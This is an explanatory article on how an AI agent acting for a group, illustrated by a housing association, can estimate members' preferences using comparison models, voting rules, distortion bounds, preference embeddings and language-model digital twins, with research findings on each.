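# Using estimates of a population's preferences in an AI agent's decisions

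## Acting for many people on an estimate of what they want

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as sending messages, booking services, changing settings and spending money. It may work for one person or for a group, called the principal population, whose members may want different things. An agent working for a group cannot ask everyone before each decision, so it may act on an estimate of what they want. The methods for making and using these estimates come from economics, recommender systems (software that picks films or news for a user) and social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision.

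A housing association with 1,000 members might hand its shared services to an agent. The agent would schedule repairs, set the heating in the common rooms, choose contractors and allot parking spaces, and might face 300 choices a week on which members could reasonably differ. If every member voted on every choice, at half a minute a ballot, each would spend two and a half hours a week voting, and most would soon stop. The film-rating site MovieLens gives some idea of how people respond to frequent questions. It asked members on its homepage how much they expected to like films they had not seen, and *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that 98.8% of the 3.0 million prompts went unanswered. At that rate, an association ballot would draw about 12 votes. Members presumably care more about their housing services than about a website's prompt, so the real figure would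 be higher, but full turnout 300 times a week is hard to imagine.

The agent could ask members about a few typical cases and reason from those, but it will never be able to ask about most of the possible choices because they vary in so many ways. A repair job has a price, a duration, a noise level, a time of day, a contractor, a guarantee and other features. With ten features and three possible values for each, there are 59,049 different jobs and about 1.7 billion pairs of jobs to compare. Preferences that depend on this many features are called high-dimensional. Members also weigh the features differently. For example, someone who works nights minds morning drilling, and someone on a small pension minds the price.

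Real datasets are just as sparse. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used answers from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The site collected over 18 million answers from 1.3 million people, but each scenario had 22 features and the average visitor gave about 14 answers, fewer than one per feature. The agent therefore has to generalise. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on language models, distinguishes three ways in which a model trained on human feedback must do this. The association's agent must use the answers it has to predict members' preferences between options they have not compared, their preferences in new situations, and the preferences of people who did not answer.

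### Utility, comparisons and votes

A person's utility for an option is a number that measures how much they value it. Their preference vector is a list of weights, one for each feature of an option. One can use these weights to compute the person's utility for any option, including options they haven't been shown.

Suppose the association needs a new boiler. Offer A costs each member £20 and cuts off the hot water for one day. Offer B costs £5 and cuts it off for two days. A member on a tight budget has weights of −0.1 per pound and −0.5 per day, so her utility is −2.5 for A and −1.5 for B. Her neighbour, who has a newborn, has weights of −0.02 per pound and −1 per day, so his utility is −1.4 for A and −2.1 for B. Both dislike paying and losing hot water, but she prefers B and he prefers A because they weigh the two differently.

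Few people could write down such weights. They find it much easier to look at two options and pick the better one, which is a pairwise comparison. To get from comparisons back to utilities, researchers need an assumption about how people choose, and the most common one is the Bradley-Terry model. In this model the chance that a person chooses B over A depends only on the difference in utility:

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(B) − u(A)))

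For the member on a tight budget, the difference is 1.0, and the formula predicts that she would pick B about 73% of the time if asked repeatedly. For her neighbour, the difference is −0.7, which gives 33%. Many versions multiply the difference by a constant that sets how reliably people choose what they value more. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes its range. At zero, both options are equally likely, and as the constant grows without limit, the probability that the person picks the option they value more approaches 100%. With a constant of 3, the first member would pick B 95% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

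A comparison records a person's choice but not the reasons for it. For instance, people who judge a chatbot's answers may weigh correctness, politeness, safety and clarity together. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes how the learning system receives only their final choice. Similarly, when a member prefers offer B, the agent can't tell from that choice whether the price or something else decided it. Finding out requires further comparisons in which the offers' features are varied.

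Once the agent has a ranking for each person, it needs a voting rule, a procedure that turns many rankings into one choice or one ranking. The Borda count is a voting rule that gives an option one point for each option ranked below it, summed over voters. Three members rank three ways to spend a small surplus:

| | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Bicycle store | Lift repair | Garden |
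| Member 2 | Garden | Lift repair | Bicycle store |
| Member 3 | Lift repair | Bicycle store | Garden |

The lift repair gets 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points, the bicycle store 3 and the garden 2. Counting only first places would have produced a three-way tie. The Borda count selects the lift repair, which nobody ranked last. Halpern and colleagues note that the rule generally favours broadly acceptable options over those with strong support from part of the group.

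Rankings do not show how much people care. Noothigattu and colleagues warn that if people would prefer to treat a young patient over an old one with probability 0.9, it does not follow that society values the young patient nine times as much. Ignoring the strength of preferences can greatly reduce average utility. Suppose 600 members slightly prefer to lock the courtyard gate at night (utility 0.5, against 0.4 for leaving it open), while 400 who come home late strongly prefer it open (0.9, against 0.1 for locking it). A majority vote locks the gate, for an average utility of 0.34. Leaving it open would have given 0.60, or 1.76 times as much.

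A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is highest. A distortion of 1 means that the method achieves the best possible average utility for every population. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) adapted this measure to AI systems trained on comparisons and proved that no method can guarantee a distortion of 1 when each person supplies a single comparison.

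### Stated and inferred preferences

A stated preference is what a person said they want on the specific matter being decided. An inferred preference is one the agent attributes to the person based on any other evidence. This distinction is stricter than the usual one in recommender research, which *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes as the difference between explicit feedback and implicit feedback, such as clicks and saves. A member who filled in a survey about heating last winter has given explicit feedback, but she has not stated a preference about this boiler.

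Inference comes in three grades, each resting on a different kind of evidence.

An agent can estimate what a member wants from that person's answers to other questions, such as by using what they said about last year's lift repair to estimate their view on the boiler. This works to the extent that the member weighs considerations the same way in both choices. In the MovieLens data, Chen and colleagues found that members' earlier forecasts about other films could not replace asking for a forecast about the film in question, even with more weight on similar films.

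An agent can estimate preferences from behaviour. If a member never uses the laundry room before noon, for example, it may conclude that she would not mind morning maintenance. Economists call these revealed preferences. *How are preferences revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) defines them as the tastes that would rationalise a person's observed actions, and distinguishes them from the person's actual interests, which can differ, for example when someone leaves a default in place. What people do also differs from what they say. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the interests that 698 news readers had declared with the articles they clicked. The most-clicked category was among the declared ones for 77% of readers, compared with 62% when profiles were randomly reassigned. On average, only about 23% of the categories on either list appeared on both. These figures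 do not show whether clicks or declared interests are the better guide. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) argues for discounting behaviour because people often choose in haste and among options they would not have picked for themselves, and many deplore online outrage but still click on it.

The agent can estimate what a member wants from other people's answers. For example, it may have no information from him on the matter but know that people who resemble him wanted offer A. Recommender systems work largely this way, though they also use the person's own record.

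Chen and colleagues give the clearest measure of how much accuracy is lost by inferring people's preferences instead of asking them. On a film-rating site, members' forecasts of their own ratings correlated 0.69 with the ratings they later gave. The correlation was 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders that the researchers trained on up to 33 million ratings, including each member's latest, and 0.34 for the site's own predictions. The gap was smaller when the task was to put two films in the right order for one member. Members were right 72% of the time and the trained recommenders 64% to 67%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On old films with many ratings, the recommenders did as well as the members or better.

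For the association, this suggests that the agent may do well enough by inferring preferences for routine choices with a long record behind them, and should save its questions for unusual ones like the boiler. This is only a rough guide, because findings about films may not carry over to boilers, and the study could score only 551 of its 26,020 forecasts, those where the member later rated the film.

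### Spread and estimation error

Suppose the agent's estimate for a new quiet-hours rule is 0.8. This could mean that 800 of 1,000 members want the rule. It could also mean that nearly all members think alike and the agent is 80% sure they are in favour. In the first case, members really do disagree, and "spread" here refers to that disagreement. In the second, the doubt comes from estimation error, the gap between what the agent believes people prefer and what they do prefer.

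The two cases are easy to confuse because in both, a member picked at random has an 80% chance of approving and the expected number of objectors is 200. But in the first case, the agent can be certain that a majority will approve and that 200 people will be unhappy. In the second, there is a 20% chance that it imposes a rule on 1,000 people who do not want it. Asking ten members would almost settle whether the group in the second case wants the rule. In the first case, asking more people would only confirm the split, so the agent would do better to look for an exemption or a different rule.

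Noothigattu and colleagues use a probability distribution over rankings to describe both a single voter and a whole society. For a single voter, the probability of a ranking is the system's confidence that the voter holds it. For the society, it is the share of voters who hold it. Averaging the individual distributions mixes the two meanings. Suppose the agent gives each of 1,000 members an 80% chance of approving. The average is 0.8 whether or not its mistakes about them are independent. If they are independent, the number who approve will almost certainly fall between 760 and 840, so the agent can count on a majority. But if all 1,000 models share a faulty assumption, the mistakes point the same way, and the agent can no longer count on one.

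Raw data does not always show whether disagreement comes from estimation error or a real spread of preferences. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) sorts disagreement in people's answers into noise, which comes from inattention or unclear instructions, and signal, which comes from their differing beliefs and experience. Noise adds to estimation error, while signal is evidence of spread. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that anonymous votes give little evidence of which is present. A 50/50 result could come from a population that answers at random, one split into two firm camps, or one that has no preference but had to choose.

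The proposed solution is to ask some people the same question twice. If a population is split into two equal camps with firm views, two people picked at random disagree half the time, but each person gives the same answer both times. If everyone answers at random, people disagree with each other half the time and contradict their own first answer just as often. The gap between these two rates measures lasting disagreement. Repeating the question doesn't distinguish random answers from missing preferences, so the ballot also needs a "no preference" option. The result is a proof checked on synthetic data, and it assumes that for a given type of person, the second answer is independent of the first. People who remember their first answer and want to look consistent would make the camps seem firmer than they are.

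### From data to a decision

An agent that works from such estimates goes through four steps, close to those that Noothigattu and colleagues laid out for self-driving cars:

1. Collect data: members' comparisons, survey answers or behaviour.
2. Model each person, for instance with a preference vector.
3. Combine the models, whether by averaging them or by predicting how each person would rank the options and letting the predictions vote, an approach known as virtual democracy.
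4. Decide, using the combined estimate alongside whatever else binds the agent, such as the law, the budget and the association's own rules.

Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the vectors of all 1.3 million people in advance, because a car about to crash has no time to process their vectors one by one. The association's agent has enough time to use each member's vector separately. A thousand members with ten weights each give 10,000 numbers, which any computer can store and search almost instantly, so averaging would discard information unnecessarily. In the boiler example, averaging the two neighbours' vectors puts offer B ahead by 0.15, which suggests near-indifference even though each neighbour clearly prefers a different offer.

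An agent might follow the estimate outright, treat it as one consideration among several, or use it only to work out whom to ask. How the agent uses the estimate matters as much as how good the estimate is, and also determines which errors count. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) studies software that stands in for absent members of a group. Its test for a stand-in is whether the group's process reaches equivalent outcomes, on average, with the stand-in as with the person. By that standard, misjudging a hundred members doesn't matter if the group still chooses the same boiler, but an error about three members matters when the vote is close.

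Each step from 1,000 people's preferences to one decision loses some information, because there are too few answers, the model is too simple for the person, or combining the estimates hides real disagreement. If nobody was asked, the inference may be mistaken or someone may have tampered with the data, and even a correct prediction that members would agree is not their consent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the whole approach. They argue that adding up preferences, even accurately, may not track people's welfare or what they could accept, and that those affected should instead agree on standards for the role an AI system fills. In the housing association, members would decide what a good building manager may and may not do before anyone estimates what they think of a boiler.

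## Describing one person's preferences with few numbers

The agent has to work out a member's preference vector from the few choices she has made.

### Fitting a preference vector

The agent lists each option's features as numbers, such as a boiler offer's cost and the number of days without hot water. For any set of weights on these features, it can use the Bradley-Terry formula to compute the probability of each of the person's recorded choices. The product of these probabilities is called the likelihood. The fitted preference vector is the set of weights with the highest likelihood, and it gives a utility for any new option whose features the agent can list.

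Suppose the member on a tight budget has made three choices. She took boiler offer B over A, which saved her £15 but left her without hot water for an extra day. On earlier jobs she paid £4 to avoid one such day and £10 to avoid three. So a day of hot water is worth between £4 and £15 to her. Suppose her real weights are −0.1 per pound and −0.5 per day, which make a day worth £5. Under these weights, her three choices have probabilities of 0.73, 0.52 and 0.62, and the likelihood, which is their product, is 0.24. If the agent changes the second weight to −1, which makes a day worth £10, the probabilities become 0.62, 0.65 and 0.88 and the likelihood rises to 0.35. The agent would therefore choose the second set of weights, and if someone then offered to save her a day without hot water for £8, it would wrongly predict that she accepts.

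Scaling up all the weights together has the same effect as raising the constant in the Bradley-Terry model. When some set of weights accounts for every recorded choice, as here, scaling those weights up always raises the likelihood, so fitting procedures usually add a penalty for large weights.

Each extra feature adds an unknown weight, while each comparison shows only which of two options a person prefers. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a theorem that the number of comparisons needed per person grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, even when many other people's answers help the system learn what everyone has in common. The theorem does not give an exact count, but if 20 comparisons were enough for ten features, a thousand features would take about 2,000. Software commonly uses about a thousand features to describe a text or an image.

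### How often a shorter description changes the choice

One way to need fewer answers is to keep only some of the features. How much this costs depends on how often the shortened vector picks a different option from the full one. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, give a formula for how often two preference vectors rank a pair of options the same way. They use it to compare groups of people who disagree, but it applies equally to one person's full vector and a shortened version:

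agreement = (π − angle) / π

The angle is the one between the two vectors, in radians. The formula comes from comparing two options. Subtracting the second option's features from the first's gives an arrow. The first option scores higher on a preference vector if the arrow points within 90 degrees of that vector, and the second scores higher otherwise. Each vector therefore splits all possible arrows into two halves, along a line at right angles to itself. If two vectors are 30 degrees apart, so are their dividing lines, and the arrows for which they rank the options differently fill two opposite wedges of 30 degrees each. That is 60 degrees out of 360, or one pair of options in six. The same reasoning works for any number of features because two vectors always lie in a common plane.

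The derivation assumes that options are spread evenly in all directions, so the arrow is as likely to point one way as any other.

Suppose a summary of a member's preferences keeps 80% of the vector's squared length (the sum of its squared weights). The summary is then √0.8, or 0.894, times as long as the original. This ratio is the cosine of the angle between them, so the angle is 26.6 degrees and the summary reverses 26.6/180, or 14.8%, of the member's choices. With 300 choices a week, the agent would misjudge this member about 44 times.

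| Squared length kept | Angle | Choices reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5.7° | 3.2% |
| 95% | 12.9° | 7.2% |
| 90% | 18.4° | 10.2% |
| 80% | 26.6° | 14.8% |
| 50% | 45.0° | 25.0% |

Even a summary that drops 1% of the squared length reverses 3.2% of choices, but most reversals occur where the person values the options almost equally. Under the same assumption, an agent that follows the 80% summary gets 89.4% of the utility gain over random choice that it would get by following the full vector.

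Real options rarely vary so evenly across features. If the dropped features vary twice as much between options as the kept ones, the two groups contribute equally to the member's decisions, and the share of reversed choices rises from 14.8% to 25%. If the dropped features vary three times as much, the share is 31%. Both figures assume that the differences between options follow a normal distribution. If two options are identical on every kept feature, the summary gives no basis for choosing between them, and the agent is wrong half the time.

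This could easily happen in practice. Suppose the summary covers price and duration but leaves out noise, and the agent uses it to shortlist three contractors. They will naturally have similar prices and finishing dates, so the choice among them depends on noise. An average error rate of 14.8% would be a poor guide to how well the agent chooses from such a shortlist.

### Describing people by a few prototypes

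A short description doesn't have to leave features out. If many members' preferences follow a few common patterns, the agent can describe each person by how much of each pattern they share. PAL, a method for predicting which AI-generated texts or images a person will like, works this way:

1. A neural network places every option on a shared map, where options that people regard as similar lie close together.
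2. The method adds a few prototypes, each a point that represents one typical ideal.
3. Each person has one mixing weight per prototype. The weights cannot be negative and they add up to one. The person's own ideal is the average of the prototypes with these weights.
4. The closer an option lies to that ideal, the more the person should like it. (A second version of PAL lets the ideal depend on the request the AI system is answering.)
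5. Training starts from random values and adjusts the map, the prototypes and everyone's mixing weights together, until they fit the recorded comparisons as well as possible.
6. For a new person, the map and the prototypes stay fixed, and the method only fits the mixing weights.

In the housing association, the prototypes might be a thrifty member, one who wants quiet and one who wants every job finished quickly, with weights of −0.10, −0.03 and −0.02 per pound. A new tenant who is 60% thrifty, 30% quiet and 10% quick would have a weight of −0.071 per pound. The same percentages would also give his weights for the other nine features. Since the percentages add up to 100%, any two of them determine the third, so two numbers describe him instead of ten.

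For a simplified version of PAL, Chen and colleagues proved that the number of comparisons needed from each person grows with the number of prototypes instead of the number of features. This requires learning the shared part from enough people, roughly the square of the number of features. An association with 1,000 members has enough for ten features, which would require about 100 people. A thousand features would require about a million, so the association would have to get the shared part from somewhere else. Part of the possible error for a newcomer comes from mistakes in the map and prototypes, and the newcomer's own answers don't reduce this part. The rest comes from the mixing weights and shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so halving it takes four times as many answers.

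In tests on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, PAL predicted 92.8% of choices for people in the training data and 91.6% for new people, using ten comparisons from each new person. Earlier personalised methods predicted about 91% for people in the training data but only 55% for new people. People in this version of the dataset differ only in whether they prefer longer summaries, as the majority does, or shorter ones, so the result shows that PAL can quickly identify which of two groups a new person belongs to. Another test also had two groups, whose differences were created by tinting pictures, with one group preferring red tones and the other blue. At the strongest setting, PAL reached 95.2%, against 75.4% for a single model of everyone.

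The gain was smaller on real choices between generated pictures, where PAL scored 70.5% and the best earlier model scored 68.0%. PAL could beat that model even with a single prototype, so the gain may not have come from modelling people separately. The researchers suggest that the strict instructions used to collect such datasets leave little room for personal taste. So there is good evidence that prototypes save data when people fall into a few clear groups, but much less evidence about a population like the association's, whose members differ in many ways at once.

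PAL also fails for people who are unlike every prototype, since an average always lies between the things averaged. If the thriftiest prototype has a weight of −0.10 per pound, no mixture can describe a member whose weight is −0.20. The failure is worse for a wheelchair user who cares about step-free access if no prototype gives it any weight, because every mixture then gives it zero weight too, however many questions she answers. If step-free access is all she cares about, her vector is at right angles to every mixture, and by the agreement formula the agent predicts her choices no better than a coin toss. The researchers suggest that a future version could keep learning new prototypes as new people arrive. Until then, an agent could set aside a few of each member's answers, check its predictions against them, and ask the member directly when the predictions are poor.

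### Preferences written as text

Members also express their preferences in emails and comments, which don't come as a list of features. An embedding model is software that turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. An agent might compare the lists for a member's email and a proposal, and take high similarity as a sign that she would support the proposal. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe found in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) that standard embedding models often give similar lists to texts with similar wording but different opinions.

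In one example, a participant wrote that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. Changing a few words reversed both claims, but a standard model rated the reversed statement as more similar to the original (0.87) than a paraphrase was (0.82). By this measure, a tenant who writes "I object to drilling before eight" is closer to someone who writes "I don't object to drilling before eight" than to someone who asks for quiet mornings.

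The researchers tested models on 11 datasets from online deliberations, with 1,462 participants and topics such as Brexit, abortion and the minimum wage. Given a text a participant had written, a model had to predict which of two other statements that person had rated higher. The best standard model was right 65.2% of the time (guessing would give 50%). To test whether it was relying on opinions or wording, the researchers had a language model rewrite participants' texts into 875 harder cases like the one above, in which the statement with the familiar wording took the opposite view. The best model's accuracy fell to 48.3%, and three other widely used models scored between 6.3% and 26.7%. The models had apparently succeeded on the real data mostly because people who agree tend to use the same words.

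The first correction was to train the models on artificial cases in which wording and opinion conflict. The best model's accuracy rose to 80.0% on the hard cases and 68.6% on the real datasets. The 68.6% figure is the better guide to practical use, because the researchers produced the hard test cases with the same instructions as the training cases.

Their other correction worked better. It leaves the embedding model unchanged and uses participants' votes on a topic to learn how to compress the model's long list of numbers into 20 that track opinion on that topic. This raised accuracy on the real datasets to 77.6%, and using more than 20 numbers did not raise it further. With about 50 comparisons on a topic, this correction was already more accurate than the first. A more flexible, nonlinear compression did worse, at 73.5%. So a person's opinion on a single topic seems to fit into a few numbers,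 provided that some people have voted on that topic. Even so, the predictions were wrong in more than one case in five, and Blair and colleagues advise against basing binding decisions on such embeddings.

### How much each person has to report

With prototypes and embeddings, an agent can ask fewer questions because it assumes that people's preferences have something in common. Theorists have also worked out how much people must report when the agent doesn't make this assumption. They measure a report in bits. Naming one of 16 options takes 4 bits, because four yes-or-no answers can identify it. In the standard setup, everyone answers the same question, each person's utilities add up to one, and the agent picks one option for the whole group. Distortion measures how far that option falls short of the best one in the worst case.

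A simple vote can select an option with far less total utility than another. Suppose 1,000 members each vote for their favourite of ten options, every option gets exactly 100 votes, and the agent breaks the tie in favour of option W. The 100 members who voted for W are nearly indifferent and value every option at 0.1, while everyone else values W at 0, so its total utility is 10. Option X's 100 supporters value it at 1, W's supporters value it at 0.1, and the other 800 members value it at 0.5, just below their own favourites. X's total utility is therefore 510, or 51 times W's. If members had also said roughly how much they valued their favourites, the agent would have seen that W's supporters hardly cared.

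*Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary* (Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues, 2019) compares kinds of ballot in this setup. In the table, m is the number of options, and the agent picks the winner without using chance. The last column shows how the worst case grows with m.

| Each person reports | Bits for 16 options | Distortion guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The favourite | 4 | grows as m² |
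| The favourite, and whether its value is high or low | 5 | grows as m√m |
| The favourite and its rough value | 6 | grows as m |
| A full ranking | 44 | grows as m² |
| A rough value for every option | 37 | stays constant |

A full ranking takes the most bits but guarantees no better growth than naming a favourite, because it still doesn't show how much people care. With fewer than 4 bits there is no guarantee. If there are fewer possible replies than options, two people who each want only one option, but different ones, may have to give the same reply. The agent then can't tell them apart and may choose something nobody wants.

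*Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting*, by Mandal, Shah and Woodruff, proves that keeping distortion down to d with m options requires each person to report about m/d bits if the question is fixed in advance, and about m/d³ bits if the agent draws the question at random and puts it to everyone. Both results leave out constants and logarithmic factors. With 1,000 options and a distortion of 5, m/d is 200 and m/d³ is 8. Halving the distortion takes about twice as many bits with a fixed question and eight times as many with a random one. If the agent may choose several options and each person benefits only from their favourite among them, the required number of bits falls in proportion to the number chosen.

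With a fixed question, a simple ballot comes close to the limit. Each person lists about m/d favourites with a rough value for each, and the agent adds up the values. The random method is harder for people because they would have to combine their utilities using random numbers that the agent announces. The agent would then add up the replies to estimate which options have the highest totals. Software could combine the utilities for them, but only if it already had a good estimate of those utilities. *Distortion in Voting with Top-t Preferences* cautions that ballots designed to save bits may be difficult for people to answer, and Mandal and colleagues themselves call bits an "extremely crude measure" of mental effort.

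Members can report much less if they don't all have to answer in the same way. In a method by Caragiannis and Procaccia that both papers describe, each person names one option, chosen at random with a probability equal to its utility for them. If an option's average utility is 0.3, about 300 of 1,000 members would name it, and the count would usually be between 270 and 330. As the population grows, distortion approaches 1. The agent learns which option is best for the group but very little about any one member, so it can choose well for a large population with far less information than it would need to model every member.

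It also helps to assume that people and options have positions in a space, and that each person prefers nearer options. Distortion then compares total distances, and no rule that avoids chance can guarantee a distortion below 3. Plurality Veto achieves this bound with one favourite and one veto per person, which takes about 8 bits for 16 options. Each option starts with one point for every person who named it as their favourite. People then take turns removing a point from the option they like least among those with points left, and the last option to run out wins.

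With 1,000 members, taking turns would be slow. Chen, Cheng and Wang (2026) show in *Tree Plurality Veto* how to replace the turns with a few rounds in which everyone answers at once. With r rounds, the distortion is at most 2r − 1. For 16 options, two rounds keep the limit at 3, but members may have to rank all 16 after naming a favourite. Three rounds raise the limit to 5, but members then rank at most four options at a time.

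## Language models as stand-ins for individual people

The methods described so far need a list of features for every option, or some votes on the topic. The association's agent will often have neither, but it may have a member's old survey answers, emails and repair requests. A large language model, which is software trained on vast amounts of text to continue any text it is given, can use this material to answer questions in her place that she has never been asked. Researchers call a model set up to answer as one particular person a digital twin. If twins were accurate enough, the agent could put all 300 of the week's choices to 1,000 of them without having to ask the members, although a twin's agreement would not count as the member's consent.

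### How researchers build and score a twin

The usual way to simulate a person is to put what is known about them into the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers, and instruct the model to reply as that person would. Published twins differ mainly in the information they use about the person. As Kinzinger and Hartmann recount in *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), Park and colleagues used transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans, about 6,500 words per person. Toubia and colleagues used survey answers from their dataset, Twin-2K-500, which holds the replies of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic choices. Kinzinger and Hartmann used records from a long-running German household survey. The alternative to a long prompt is fine-tuning, which changes the model's internal settings by training it further on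 recorded answers.

To test a twin, researchers hold back some of the person's answers, ask the twin the same questions and measure the gap between the two answers. On a scale from 1 to 7 the largest possible gap is 6, so a twin that answers 6 where the person answered 5 is off by one-sixth and scores 0.83. The twin's accuracy is the average of these scores. People don't always repeat their own answers, so a twin can't achieve a perfect score. Researchers therefore ask the person the same questions again some weeks later, score the two sets of answers against each other in the same way, and divide the twin's accuracy by that score.

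On Twin-2K-500, the twins' accuracy was about 0.72, which is 88% of the roughly 0.82 that people scored in matching their own earlier answers when they answered the same questions again. Park and colleagues' interview-based twins scored 83% on a standard survey of American opinion, compared with 74% for a model given only demographic facts.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared such twins with a much simpler method, which predicts each person's answer to a question as the average of other people's answers and uses no information about the person. On Twin-2K-500, the average reached 92.6% of people's own consistency, while the twins reached 89.0% in the same calculation. The average also beat the published models in three other datasets, and its lead across all four ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

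The agent has no average to use for a question it hasn't asked anyone. But once some members of the population have answered, their average is likely to predict another member's answer more accurately than a language model standing in for that member would.

### High accuracy with little knowledge of the person

Suppose 800 of 1,000 members want the new quiet-hours rule and 200 don't. A system that predicts yes for everyone is 80% accurate but identifies no objectors. A second system predicts no for 120 members, 60 of whom do object. It is also 80% accurate, because it is wrong about the other 60 and the 140 objectors it missed. But half of the members it picks out are objectors, compared with a fifth of all members, so unlike the first system, it would help an agent choose people to consult.

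Correlation distinguishes the two systems. For each question, it measures whether people with higher answers have twins with higher answers. It is 1 if the twins' answers track the people's answers perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. The system that finds 60 objectors has a correlation of 0.28. The system that always predicts yes is counted as 0 because its answers never vary.

Predicting the right number of objectors doesn't help by itself. A system that predicted "no" for 200 members picked at random would get the total right, but its correlation would still be about 0 and its accuracy would fall to 68%.

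### A test on 164 new outcomes

The largest test of digital twins measured both accuracy and correlation. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a certain job. The researchers put the same questions to each person's twin, which was GPT-4.1 prompted with that person's earlier answers. They also tested the model with less information about each person.

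| What the model received about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

In accuracy, hundreds of answers added nothing statistically significant to 14 demographic facts, and only 0.014 to knowing nothing about the person. They did raise the correlation, but a correlation of 0.20 means that the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the differences between people. (The correlation is above zero even with no personal information because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

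Correlation can also rise a lot while accuracy barely changes. On a question about feeling a lack of control, the full set of answers raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but accuracy only from 0.89 to 0.91. Peng and colleagues explain this with two people of similar background who rate themselves 2 and 4. A model given only their background might predict 3 for both. Given their earlier answers as well, it might predict 3 and 5, which puts them in the right order but is still one point off for each.

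The researchers distinguish five systematic distortions in the twins' answers. One is that the twins are too similar to each other. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, so counting twins' votes would usually understate how much members differ. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answers differed on average by 0.175 from those the model gave with no personal information, and by 0.252 from those of the person it represented.

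The twins' answers were even closer, at 0.132, to those the model gave from demographic facts alone. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign of stereotyping. In the association, the twins of two pensioners might give nearly the same answer about the heating even if the pensioners had told the agent different things. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education and income, and for people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance.

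Some of the twins' answers differed consistently from those of the people they stood in for. The twins expressed more trust in others, accepted hiring by algorithm more readily and rated online targeting as less intrusive. An agent that relied on twins would probably overestimate how willing members are to leave decisions to software.

The fifth distortion is that twins know too much and reason too well. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) shows this clearly in twins run on several other models. In one task, participants estimate the number of African countries after being given an arbitrary number, which usually pulls people's guesses towards it. Twins based on one model gave the correct figure, 54, in 99.95% of cases. In a vaccine scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, but only 0.2% to 9.4% of twins did, depending on which of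 five models they were based on. Twins may therefore miss the objections of members who misread a tariff or fear a small risk.

### What the twins miss

If people answered largely at random, the correlations would be low however good the twins were. Twin-2K-500 allows a check because participants answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average answer to each question from each person's answer and found that about 61% of the remaining variation persisted. The twins' predictions accounted for 5% of the remaining variation, so most of what they missed was lasting differences between people.

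Most of that difference is specific to the question. Only 6 of the 61 points came from general tendencies, such as some members being harder to please than others about everything. The other 55 came from reactions to particular questions, such as a member minding drilling more than most people do but not caring about parking. The twins recovered about a third of the general tendency and a tenth of the question-specific part. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of the question-specific part. When a choice recurs, the agent should therefore check the member's previous answer before consulting her twin.

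On the mega-study's questions, the newer models GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro all explained less of the differences between people than GPT-4.1 did. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the participants' earlier answers raised the variation among twins from 63% to 93% of the variation among people, but the question-specific variation that the twins recovered fell from 4.3 points to 1.7. Like the system that picked 200 objectors at random, the fine-tuned model produced roughly the right amount of disagreement but assigned much of it to the wrong people.

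The survey records contain more predictive information than the twins used. Ahn and colleagues fitted a regression to other participants' data to predict people's answers to each new question from their earlier answers. It explained 9.0% of the differences between people in the mega-study, about twice as much as the twins' 4.4%. On Twin-2K-500 it explained 15.4%, against the twins' 5.3%. The regression had an advantage because it used several hundred people's answers to each new question, while the twins had none. The association's agent could gain a similar advantage by asking part of the membership, and would then have less reason to use a twin.

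### Material close to the question

Twins do better when the prompt contains information relevant to the question. The Twin-2K-500 twins recovered roughly a quarter of the question-specific part on ten questions about support for government policies, but less than 1% on 29 questions on other topics. Ahn and colleagues could not tell whether the prompts lacked the relevant information for those 29 questions or the model failed to use it. The prompts included people's party and ideology, which may explain the better results on policy.

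Zhang and Ma varied what they told language models about a person before the models filled in a personality questionnaire as that person. The person's answers to closely related questions worked nearly as well as the full set, and occasionally better. Demographic facts alone worked much worse.

The German twins have the best figures, perhaps for the same reason. For each of 500 people, Kinzinger and Hartmann gave three freely available models up to 766 of the person's answers and tested them on 183 others. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation was 0.59, three times the mega-study's average. However, they had split one survey's questions at random between the prompt and the test, so the two often covered the same subjects. Many test questions were about work, housing, income or migration, and a model can infer much about someone's income from their job. Only seven of the 183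 test questions (3.8%) were about attitudes, values or personality. The result shows that a twin can fill in missing facts about a person, but is weak evidence that it can predict their preferences.

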